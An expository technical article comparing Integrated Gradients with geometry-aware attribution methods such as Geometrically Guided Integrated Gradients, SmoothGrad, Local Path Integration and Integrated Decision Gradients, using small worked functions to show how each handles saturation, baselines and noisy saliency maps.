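# Geometry-aware alternatives to Integrated Gradients for neural network attribution

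## Gradients, Integrated Gradients and scaled inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, called its attribution. The score should reflect how much the feature matters to that output. For an image, the features are pixels, and their attributions can be drawn as a picture called a saliency map. People who build neural networks use these maps for debugging, for instance to check that a network that labels a photograph "camera" relies on the camera and not on the table beneath it.

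Integrated Gradients (IG) is among the most popular attribution methods. Three researchers at Google proposed it in 2016 and gave it its standard form in 2017. IG averages a network's gradients over scaled-down copies of the input, from a blank reference up to the input itself. Its maps of photographs are often speckled, with bright dots far from the object. Several later methods use the same components as IG but try to improve on it by using the geometry of the network, meaning the shape of the surface that the output traces as the input varies.

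### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier is a function F that takes an image x, a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and returns a score for a class such as "reflex camera". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue.

F can be either the logit or the softmax probability of a class, and attributions for the two can look quite different. The logit is the raw number the network produces for each class, and it has no upper or lower limit. The softmax exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probability of a class can therefore rise merely because another class's logit falls, and once it is close to 1 it can barely increase.

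The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at the actual input. It measures how fast the score would change if that feature changed slightly, and standard software computes it for all pixels in a single backward pass. In a linear model, these derivatives are the model's coefficients, and practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by its feature's value to see what that feature contributes. Gradient times input applies the same method to neural networks, multiplying each derivative by its feature's value.

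Gradients can be a poor measure of which pixels a deep network relies on. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took a photograph that a 22-layer network classified as "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network used those areas, they blacked them out and ran the picture again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need the pixels there, despite their large gradients.

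### Saturation

The explanation they offered is saturation: in some regions the output barely changes, so that gradients are near zero even for features that matter. A function of one variable is enough to show it. Let

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. At x = 0 the function equals 0. It climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output rose from 0 to 1 on the way to x = 2, and x is the only feature there is to credit.

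A rise has to be measured from a starting point. This is the baseline, x′, a reference input that represents absent information, often a black image. The scaled inputs x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, form a straight line from the baseline to the input x. With a zero baseline, a scaled input is αx, so α = 0.2 gives the same photograph at a fifth of its brightness.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used these scaled inputs first to measure saturation. They plotted the probability of the top class against α for thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Every curve flattened, most of them by about α = 0.2. The logits and the activity of the network's internal layers flattened too, so the softmax, which squashes large values, was not the only cause. Saturation is not a sign of bad training either, since the network was accurate. The researchers guessed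 that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features.

### From interior gradients to Integrated Gradients

If the output changes mostly at low α, that is a natural place to look for informative gradients. The 2016 paper calls the gradients at all the scaled inputs interior gradients. In the camera photograph, the interior gradients at low α were large and fell on the camera. As α grew, the largest gradients shifted to the area above the camera, but by then they were close to zero. On this view, the vanilla gradient, which is taken at α = 1, misses most of the change in the output.

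The proposed explanation for why dimmed copies of a photograph reveal anything about the original is speculative. A ReLU network contains many units that act as switches, and gradually raising the input from a blank baseline flips them one after another. The scaled inputs may therefore capture most of the switching that leads to the final prediction.

A whole film is awkward as an explanation, so they added the interior gradients up along the path and called the result integrated gradients. The 2016 formula allowed any smooth path from baseline to input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made the straight line part of the definition:

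IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i over all scaled inputs, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline. In the saturated example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path, where the scaled input 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the change is 2, so IG gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

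No one can evaluate this integral exactly for a large network, so in practice a finite sum over m equally spaced scaled inputs replaces it:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each term requires one ordinary gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

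Early evidence that IG improves on the vanilla gradient was encouraging but modest. On 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, IG put a larger share of its attribution inside the box in 82 cases, with an average difference of 8.4%. The study acknowledged that a network may legitimately use what surrounds an object, so a tighter fit to the box does not prove that an explanation is better. More recent results are less favorable to IG. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) removed pixels in order of their attribution and tracked how fast the class probability fell, across three image collections and two networks. On its score, where lower is better, IG with a black baseline averaged 0.264, the vanilla gradient with its signs kept averaged 0.254, and gradient times input averaged 0.199. Although IG fixes saturation in the one-variable example,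 it does not necessarily rank pixels better in a real network.

### A calculation with two features

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the scaled inputs are (α, α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α along this line, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is ½. The same holds for x₂, so IG gives (½, ½). Gradient times input gives (1, 1), which sums to 2 even though the output is 1.

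With the baseline at (1, 0) instead, the first feature's factor x₁ − x′₁ is 0, so IG becomes (0, 1). Neither answer is wrong. The first divides up the change from both features being absent to both being present, while the second covers only the change from adding x₂ when x₁ is already present.

For the same function, the finite sum makes the attributions too large. With m steps and the zero baseline, each feature receives (m + 1)/(2m) instead of ½, which is 0.625 for four steps, 0.525 for twenty and 0.505 for a hundred. At twenty steps, the two attributions add up to 1.05, which is 5% too much.

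### What the axioms require

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the 2017 paper on IG, no longer relies on tests like the one with the boxes. If the score drops after someone blacks out a pixel, the pixel may have mattered, or the network may never have been trained on images with holes in them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could think of no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from damage done by the experiment, so they wrote down properties that any attribution method should have and called them axioms.

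Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The vanilla gradient violates this in the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A companion axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that F does not depend on, such as x₂ when F is x₁².

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if their architectures differ. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and one that returns x give the same output for every x, so their attributions must agree. Gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function, and IG inherits it.

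Completeness requires that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For x₁x₂ with the zero baseline, the attributions ½ and ½ sum to the output difference, 1 − 0. IG satisfies completeness because adding up a function's slope along any path from the baseline to the input gives the function's total change.

Symmetry requires that if swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they must receive equal attributions, as they do in the product example. Linearity concerns combinations of models, such as the ensemble in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), whose members vote with fixed weights. A feature's attribution for the ensemble should be the weighted sum of its attributions for the members.

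IG has all of these properties, but other attributions are sometimes sensible too. One example is min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. A rule from game theory, which switches features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

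### Why the maps look noisy

None of the axioms rules out noisy attribution maps. On photographs, IG regularly assigns strong attributions to scattered areas of background unrelated to the predicted class, and researchers have traced this noise to several sources.

One is saturation, which IG was supposed to avoid by collecting its gradients where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, checked whether it does. They split the path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, computed IG separately for each part, and compared the overall size of the two maps on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

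| Network | α at which 90% of the rise is complete | Size of the late map relative to the early map |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The late stretch accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, yet it contributes the larger map in all three networks. Its map is also noisier. When Miglani and colleagues blacked out pixels in the order of each map, the early map separated important from unimportant pixels better than full IG did, and the late map did worst. In one example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the gradients at α = 0.02 alone explain the prediction very well.

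IG can produce large attributions along a stretch of the path where the output hardly changes, because the contributions of individual pixels can be large and still cancel. Suppose the logit contains a term c(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two background pixels of equal brightness. With a black baseline they stay equal in every scaled input, so the term is always 0. IG nonetheless gives one pixel +c times its brightness and the other −c times its brightness. These attributions sum to zero, so completeness holds, but the map shows two bright dots. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured a similar effect in a real network. The full gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path, and the rest of the gradient pointed in similar directions from one scaled input to the next, so averaging did not remove it.

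The derivative of a softmax probability S contains the logit's derivative multiplied by S(1 − S), which is 0.25 at S = 0.5 but about 0.006 at the camera photograph's 0.9938. This helps to explain why the interior gradients of 2016, which were gradients of a probability, had almost vanished at high α, while Miglani and colleagues, who worked with logits, found them still large. Using the probability shrinks the gradients at high α only when the network is confident there.

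The stray gradients come from the sharp curvature of the output. Very close to almost any image are others that look the same but get a much higher or much lower score from the network, so the output has steep slopes in directions unrelated to the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) traces this to training, which rewards correct outputs but does nothing to keep input gradients smooth. Earlier work cited in that paper found that gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. Averaging along a path removes only some of these fluctuations.

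Approximating the integral with a coarse sum also adds error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates that the error from each step grows with the square of the step's length and with how fast the gradient changes there. Doubling the number of equal steps therefore roughly halves the total error, and most of what remains comes from places where the gradient changes quickly. Users can check for this error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the difference between the two equals the numerical error of the summed integral. The check can still miss errors in single pixels that cancel across the image. Coarse summation is the least serious source of noise because using more steps fixes it, and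 Miglani and colleagues already used 200.

The baseline is harder to repair. Since IG multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets exactly 0, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale receive no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, so IG assigns blood sugar no importance in a prediction of grave danger. A random-noise baseline avoids this systematic gap but still leaves accidental gaps wherever a random value falls close to the true one. The usual remedy is to average over several noise baselines. In Kavak and Wachinger's pixel-removal test, where lower scores are better, IG with a straight-line path scored 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.127 with a single noise image, and 0.090 when averaged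 over sixteen noise images.

The baseline also determines which inputs the path passes through. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) built a two-feature function with a single bump and moved the bump around a circle, always far from the input being explained. IG's attributions changed markedly whenever the bump crossed the line between baseline and input. They call such effects shadows, and they object to giving the early part of the path the same weight as the input itself, whereas Miglani and colleagues would discard the late part. Both can be right, because a gradient near the baseline may reflect either the decisive rise in the score or just a feature of very dark images, and IG cannot distinguish the two.

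IG computes gradients at points along the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages them. Guided IG (Kapishnikov and colleagues) bends the path to avoid large gradients but still integrates along it. *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (Rahman, Lewis and Plis, 2022) introduces GGIG, which changes both the points used and the way their gradients are combined. From each scaled input, GGIG moves towards a higher class score, and for each pixel it keeps the largest gradient found across all the points visited.

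## How Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients works

### The algorithm

To run GGIG, the user chooses a baseline x′, a number of intervals n, a number of ascent steps m and a step size η, which Rahman and colleagues call the learning rate. The starting points divide the line from the baseline to the input x into equal parts:

x(k, 0) = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), for k = 0, 1, …, n

At k = 0 this is the baseline, and at k = n it is the input itself. Each starting point then moves m times in the direction of the gradient at its current position, a procedure called gradient ascent:

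x(k, j + 1) = x(k, j) + η ∇F(x(k, j))

Here F is the logit of the predicted class, and ∇F is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the pixels. A pixel gets brighter if brightening it raises the logit and darker if darkening it does, by an amount proportional to its derivative. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The attribution of pixel i is the largest of its derivatives at any of these points:

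GGIGᵢ(x) = max over k and j of ∂F(x(k, j))/∂xᵢ

The method takes the maximum separately for each pixel. One pixel's score may come from a nearly black copy of the photograph and its neighbour's from a copy at full brightness, so the finished map may not be the gradient at any single point. Despite the method's name, its formula contains no integral or average.

Rahman and colleagues used a zero baseline and a learning rate of 0.0001. For MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, they took 200 ascent steps from each starting point. The small network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. Rahman's dissertation, *Deep Interpretability Methods for Neuroimaging* (2022), reports the same baseline, learning rate and number of steps for all experiments, with 50 interpolation points. These include experiments on two large ImageNet networks, ResNet-101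 and Inception-v3. The step size is small because the surface is "highly unsmooth", so a gradient is reliable only over a short distance.

### What it costs

Each ascent step requires one gradient, so GGIG computes (n + 1) × m gradients per image. With 50 intervals and 200 steps, that makes 10,200. (The written formula also includes the gradient at the end of each ascent, which adds another 51.)

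| Method | Gradients per image | Longest chain of gradients that depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 1 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 | 1 |
| IG, 300 steps | 300 | 1 |
| GGIG, 50 intervals and 200 ascent steps | 10,200 | 200 |

GGIG therefore needs about 200 times as many gradients as IG with 50 steps, and 34 times as many as IG with 300. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), which introduces a later path method, reports that 300-step IG took 11.6 seconds per image on ResNet-101 and 14.9 seconds on Inception-v3, using a single modern graphics processor. At the same speed per gradient, GGIG would take about six and a half minutes per image on ResNet-101 and eight and a half on Inception-v3.

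Rahman acknowledges the extra computation but points out that the ascents from different starting points can run in parallel, so GGIG can take only as long as a single ascent. This holds if the processor has room for 51 copies of the image at once. The total computation stays the same, and the 200 steps within an ascent have to run in order because each begins where the previous one ended. IG can process all its scaled inputs in parallel because they are known in advance.

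Memory is less of a problem, because a program can keep one map of the largest values so far and update it with each new gradient. Storing all 10,200 gradients for a photograph with 150,000 values would take about six gigabytes.

### What the maximum keeps and loses

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, shows the advantage of taking a maximum. With a zero baseline, the average gradient is ½ for the input x = 2 but only 1/10 for x = 10, because the flat stretch takes up more of the line from the baseline to the input. IG compensates by multiplying the average by the distance from the baseline, which gives 1 in both cases. GGIG also gives 1 in both cases, without the multiplication, because one starting point on the slope is enough to give a gradient of 1, however long the flat stretch is.

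The drawback is that GGIG measures the steepest slope, which can differ greatly from a feature's contribution. The function min(10x, 1) also rises from 0 to 1, but ten times as fast. IG gives x an attribution of 1 for both functions, while GGIG gives 1 for the first and 10 for min(10x, 1). Two pixels that add the same amount to a logit can therefore have very different GGIG scores.

The maximum also discards evidence against a class. Take

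F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1)

at the input (2, 2) with the baseline (0, 0). The first feature raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so the output is 0 at both ends of the line. Both features are saturated at the input, and the vanilla gradient is (0, 0). IG gives (1, −1), which correctly describes two opposing effects.

The gradient is (1, −1) at GGIG's starting points on the first half of the line and (0, 0) at those on the second half. The largest derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so GGIG returns (1, 0), which gives x₂ the same score as a feature that has no effect on the function. The ascent does not change this result, because it raises x₁ and lowers x₂ from the unsaturated points, where the derivative for x₂ remains −1, and leaves the saturated points where they are.

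A feature gets a negative score only if its derivative is negative at every point GGIG visits. This is true of x₂ in the linear function x₁ − x₂, for which GGIG and the vanilla gradient both give (1, −1). The condition is much harder to meet in a deep network, where each pixel has thousands of recorded derivatives and a single zero or positive one rules out a negative score.

Rahman and colleagues use the plain signed maximum, but either of two small changes to the formula would alter how it handles negative evidence. Taking absolute values before the maximum would give (1, 1), so x₂ would appear in the map but look like evidence for the class. Keeping the derivative with the largest absolute value, with its sign, would give (1, −1). The plain signed maximum may be enough for someone who only wants to see which parts of a photograph support its label, but it is a poor choice for investigating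 why a network was unsure, since the pixels that lowered the logit are often what the user wants to find.

A maximum is also more sensitive to noise than an average. Suppose that the derivative for an irrelevant background pixel varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 independent values would typically be about 0.14 away from zero, but the largest would be about 2.2. More samples bring the average closer to zero and push the maximum further away. Successive gradients in an ascent are far from independent, so these numbers do not apply directly to GGIG, but the maximum can only grow as GGIG visits more points. GGIG therefore produces a clean map only if the peaks on the object are higher than the peaks in the background. The published maps suggest that they often are, at least for the pixels with the highest scores.

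### What the ascent adds

Rahman and colleagues compare the ascent to activation maximisation, a technique for visualising what a network has learned. The technique starts with random noise or an existing picture and repeatedly changes it to increase the network's response to a class, such as "leopard". The resulting picture shows what the network associates with leopards in general. GGIG applies the same update to the scaled inputs, but it discards the altered pictures and keeps their gradients.

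The reasoning is that the gradients that appear as the logit rises are the most "discriminative", and that the surface around the input contains information about how the network responds to it. The first claim is open to question because the ascent follows one logit and ignores the others. A spotted coat, for example, may raise the jaguar logit as much as the leopard logit, so a higher leopard logit does not necessarily separate leopards from other animals.

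The ascent also cannot help in a saturated region, where the gradient is zero and the point therefore doesn't move. GGIG overcomes saturation only because some of its starting points lie elsewhere on the line. In a ReLU network, the logit is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so all the steps within such a region record the same gradient. The ascent finds larger derivatives only where the surface gets steeper on the way up.

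The product F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has this property. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so each feature's derivative grows with the other feature. At the input (1, 0) with a zero baseline, the output is 0 at both ends of the line. IG gives (0, 0) because the derivative for x₁ is 0 all along the line and x₂ does not differ from its baseline. The vanilla gradient is (0, 1) because raising x₂ would increase the output.

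Suppose GGIG takes ten ascent steps of size 0.1 from the input. The first step moves the point to (1, 0.1), where the gradient is (0.1, 1). The second moves it to (1.01, 0.2). Both features are now increasing, and a larger value of one makes the other grow faster. Every step multiplies the sum x₁ + x₂ by 1.1 and the difference x₁ − x₂ by 0.9. After ten steps the sum is 2.59 and the difference is 0.35, so the point is at (1.47, 1.12). The gradient there is (1.12, 1.47).

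The other starting points lie closer to the baseline and produce smaller gradients, so these are the GGIG scores. Both features get credit for an interaction that is absent from the input, where x₂ is 0 and changing x₁ alone has no effect. The output rises from 0 at the input to 1.65 at the end of the ascent. The scores reasonably indicate what would increase the output, but they are misleading as an explanation of the original output.

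The same behaviour can be useful when both features are present but weak. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a study of other attribution methods for image classifiers, warns that IG can fail on multiplicative interactions because individual pixels may have small gradients even where the signal is located. At the input (0.1, 0.1), the gradient of x₁x₂ is (0.1, 0.1), and ten ascent steps of size 0.1 increase the gradient to (0.26, 0.26). The ascent makes a faint interaction easier to detect, but it does not distinguish a faint interaction from one the ascent itself created.

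With the published settings, the effect in this example almost disappears. After 200 steps of size 0.0001, the point has moved only from (1, 0) to (1.0002, 0.02), and the GGIG scores are (0.02, 1.00), very close to the vanilla gradient. Since 200 × 0.0001 is 0.02, the ascent changes a pixel by at most about 2% of the largest derivative with respect to that pixel along the path.

In a photograph, however, such small movements can add up. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that each of the 150,000 derivatives has size 0.05 and stays constant. Every value would then move by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The change would be invisible, but the logit would rise by 150,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 7.5. These figures are only illustrative, because Rahman and colleagues do not report how far their images or logits moved.

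If an ascent works like this, it raises the logit mostly through faint changes spread over the whole picture. These changes follow the same steep directions that make IG's maps noisy. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that most of the full gradient points away from IG's line, so each step of the ascent moves mostly sideways to that line. The ascent could lead to gradients that describe the object better, or further into the network's irregularities.

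Rahman and colleagues did not test a version of GGIG that takes the maximum over the scaled inputs without the ascent, or one that carries out the ascent but averages the gradients. Their higher scores for GGIG therefore do not show whether the maximum, the ascent or the combination is responsible. This also matters for the amount of computation, because all of the 200-fold increase comes from the ascent, and a maximum over the scaled inputs alone needs about as many gradients as IG.

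The ascent can also be used without taking a maximum. *MFABA* (2023) describes a method that uses gradient ascent on the loss to change the input until its label changes. For each pixel, it multiplies the average gradient over each step by the pixel's change during that step, then adds up the products. Applied to the ten steps on x₁x₂, this rule would give scores that sum to 1.65, exactly the rise in the output over the ascent. GGIG's scores have no such total because they don't use the length of the steps.

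### The missing factor

GGIG leaves out IG's factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, for two reasons that Rahman and colleagues take from earlier research.

The first is that the input can dominate the product. A handwritten digit is a set of white strokes on a black background, so multiplying almost any gradients by its pixel values produces a map shaped like the digit. The map may look like a convincing explanation even when the gradients are meaningless. In earlier tests, such maps changed little even when the gradients changed drastically.

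The other reason is that a gradient and a contribution measure different things. For F = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), with a zero baseline, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₂ contributes 10 of the total 13. GGIG gives (3, 1) and IG gives (3, 10). Leaving out the input-minus-baseline factor is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' interest in sensitivity, but a user who wants to know how much each input contributed to the score of 13 needs it.

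They also removed the factor from the version of IG in their comparisons. Their version is the average gradient over the scaled inputs, which gives (3, 1) in the linear example and (½, −½) for min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1). It no longer satisfies completeness. The advantage of removing the factor from both methods is that it cannot cause a difference between their maps. But GGIG's higher scores are relative to a modified IG, so they cannot show how GGIG compares with the method that Sundararajan and colleagues defined. The difference between the two versions of IG is large on MNIST, where the factor would have set the attribution of every black background pixel to exactly 0.

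Rahman and colleagues also claim that leaving out the factor "resolves the baseline issue". It solves part of the problem, because GGIG, unlike standard IG, can give a nonzero score to a pixel whose value equals the baseline's. It does this for x₂ in the product example, where the input is (1, 0).

But the baseline still determines where the line begins, and therefore which gradients GGIG collects. Suppose a model outputs min(2x, 1), where x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the pixel is light grey, with x = 0.75. With a black baseline, some of the starting points lie below 0.5, where the gradient is 2, so GGIG gives the pixel an attribution of 2. With a white baseline, all the starting points lie between 0.75 and 1, where the gradient is 0, so the ascent never moves and the attribution is 0.

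IG also gives different scores for the two baselines, 1 for black and 0 for white, but each score is the change in output from the baseline to light grey. GGIG's scores of 2 and 0 have no equivalent interpretation. The published experiments could not have revealed this dependence on the baseline, because they all used a zero baseline.

GGIG could avoid the baseline by starting only from the input, but it would then lose its protection against saturation, because an ascent that starts in a flat region cannot progress. Later researchers still regard the baseline as an open problem. Martino and Tschiatschek list it first among the design choices that IG is sensitive to, and *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) argues that variants of IG still depend on baselines chosen by the user. That paper proposes a method that needs no reference input and explores how the network's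 confidence in a class collapses.

### Input space and parameter space

GGIG explores the geometry of input space. It changes the image's pixels while keeping the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed. The surface it climbs is the logit as a function of the image. Rahman and colleagues describe the method as using the "local geometry of the model parameter space", but parameter space is the set of all possible weight settings.

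To motivate GGIG, the paper cites research on the loss landscape, the surface that a network's training loss traces as its weights vary. That research found, for example, that averaging the weights from different stages of training can improve a network's accuracy on new data. Such results concern networks with similar weights and give no direct reason to expect that neighbouring images will have more informative gradients, so the case for GGIG has to rest on its own experiments. The dissertation's abstract refers instead to the "functional space" that a model has learned, which is closer to what the algorithm does, although the chapter on GGIG keeps the loss-landscape wording.

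The language of parameter space fits another method much better. In a workshop paper, Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022), in *Geometrically Guided Saliency Maps*, presented GGIG together with Geometric Ensemble Gradients. They started from the observation that the loss surface around a trained network has many local minima, so that networks with slightly different weights can perform equally well. Geometric Ensemble Gradients samples nearby networks with the same loss, computes a saliency map of the same image for each one, and averages the maps. For R networks with weights w₁ to w_R, the attribution of pixel i is

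(1/R) × Σᵣ ∂F(x; wᵣ)/∂xᵢ

The ensemble method keeps the image fixed and changes the weights, the reverse of GGIG. The idea is that details that differ between equally good networks are probably accidents of training, and averaging should remove them. In the workshop paper, both methods improved on the vanilla gradient and IG on MNIST and ImageNet. The longer paper on GGIG does not include the ensemble method.

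*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) makes a similar comparison, showing the average gradient of 50 trained ResNet-18 networks beside the gradients of single networks for the same photograph. Independently trained networks can differ much more than close neighbours of one network do. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image and a linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same predictions, and so the same loss, on the training data. If the trained model has weights (1, 0), sampling evenly among its close neighbours gives an average gradient near (1, 0). Averaging over many independently trained models could give (½, ½) if half of them rely on the other pixel.

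The choice of average depends on the purpose. The average (½, ½) shows that both pixels carry the same information, which is useful to someone studying the data. But it would mislead an engineer debugging the model with weights (1, 0), because that model ignores the second pixel and will fail if the first is damaged.

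## Other ways to combine gradients from scaled or nearby inputs

The vanilla gradient uses a single gradient, IG averages many along a line, and GGIG keeps the largest for each pixel. Several other methods collect gradients at similar points but combine them differently.

A small function with four features makes the differences easy to see:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = min(2x₁, 2) + h(x₂) − h(x₃), where h(t) = t + 2 ReLU(t − 1)

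The input is (2, 2, 2, 2) and the baseline is all zeros. x₁ represents a pixel on the object, and x₂ and x₃ represent background pixels with opposite effects. F does not depend on x₄. Along the straight line from the baseline, the output rises from 0 to 2 over the first half and then stays at 2. The gradient is (2, 1, −1, 0) on the first half and (0, 3, −3, 0) on the second.

Because F is a sum of separate terms, the features unambiguously contribute 2, 4, −4 and 0. IG returns exactly these scores. Many people would still call the 4 and the −4 noise, because they cancel and belong to the background.

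### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivative with respect to one pixel along a very short line from a photograph to a copy that looked identical. The derivative fluctuated widely, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. They concluded that a local average of gradients is more meaningful than the gradient at any one point.

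The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Its evidence is a visual comparison on 200 randomly chosen images, in which SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of IG and the vanilla gradient. The paper leaves open the possibility that the scattered pixels matter to the network, in which case smoothing would hide their importance.

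Later researchers disagree about what the average represents. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. Myana and colleagues describe the average as the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the network. For a smooth function, the two descriptions are equivalent. For example, the derivative of x⁴ is 4x³, and its average under noise is 4x³ + 12xσ², where the extra term comes from a higher derivative. The blurred network is the more useful description for ReLU networks, because their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series leaves out the effect of a nearby kink that the average includes.

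SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the four-feature example, 10% noise means σ = 0.2, and x₁ falls from 2 to below 1 in only about three of every ten million samples. SmoothGrad therefore gives (0, 3, −3, 0), the same as the vanilla gradient. Applying IG to every noisy copy solves this, but 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradients.

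### Local Path Integration

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, keep IG's formula but replace the black baseline with reference images similar to the input:

LPIᵢ(x) = average over x′ in D(x) of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

D(x) is a collection of such references. The motivating example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two features reverses even though the same linear formula applies at both inputs. A reference within the same linear region would avoid this, because the gradient would be (3, 1) along the whole line from the reference to the input.

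IG's scores in this example correctly measure contributions to the change from zero, so they mislead only someone who wants local sensitivities. A nearby reference does not guarantee the 3-to-1 ratio either. With the reference (1.4, 1.2), the input (1.5, 1.5) gets scores of (0.3, 0.3), because x₂ has moved three times as far as x₁. If the references in one linear region are spread evenly around the input, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ average to zero and so do the scores. Saturation also returns in the four-feature example, where the reference (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) gives x₁ a score of 0.

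In practice, the references are much less local than this argument implies. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues sorted the training images by the network's logits into only nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, although ImageNet has a thousand classes. They divided each group further and used the image nearest the centre of each subgroup as a reference. Lines from these images to the input must cross many linear regions, so the theory about a single region cannot explain the results.

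Local Path Integration performed fairly well when Yang, Akhtar and colleagues evaluated it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two common tests. The insertion test restores pixels in order of attribution and records how quickly the class score recovers, so higher is better. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so lower is better. On ResNet-34, Local Path Integration scored 0.547 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion, against 0.489 and 0.425 for IG. The vanilla gradient had a better deletion score than either, at 0.175. On a combined measure, five of these references worked better than twenty random training images, which suggests that choosing similar images helps.

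### Integrated Decision Gradients

If the noise comes from stretches where the output barely changes, a natural remedy is to give those stretches less weight. Miglani and colleagues did this when they kept only the early part of the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* replaces their cut-off with a continuous weight, the rate at which the output changes along the path:

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) × (dF/dα) dα

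Both derivatives are evaluated at the scaled input at α. In the four-feature example, dF/dα is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the scores are (8, 4, −4, 0). The large background gradients from the second half no longer affect the scores, and x₁ now ranks first.

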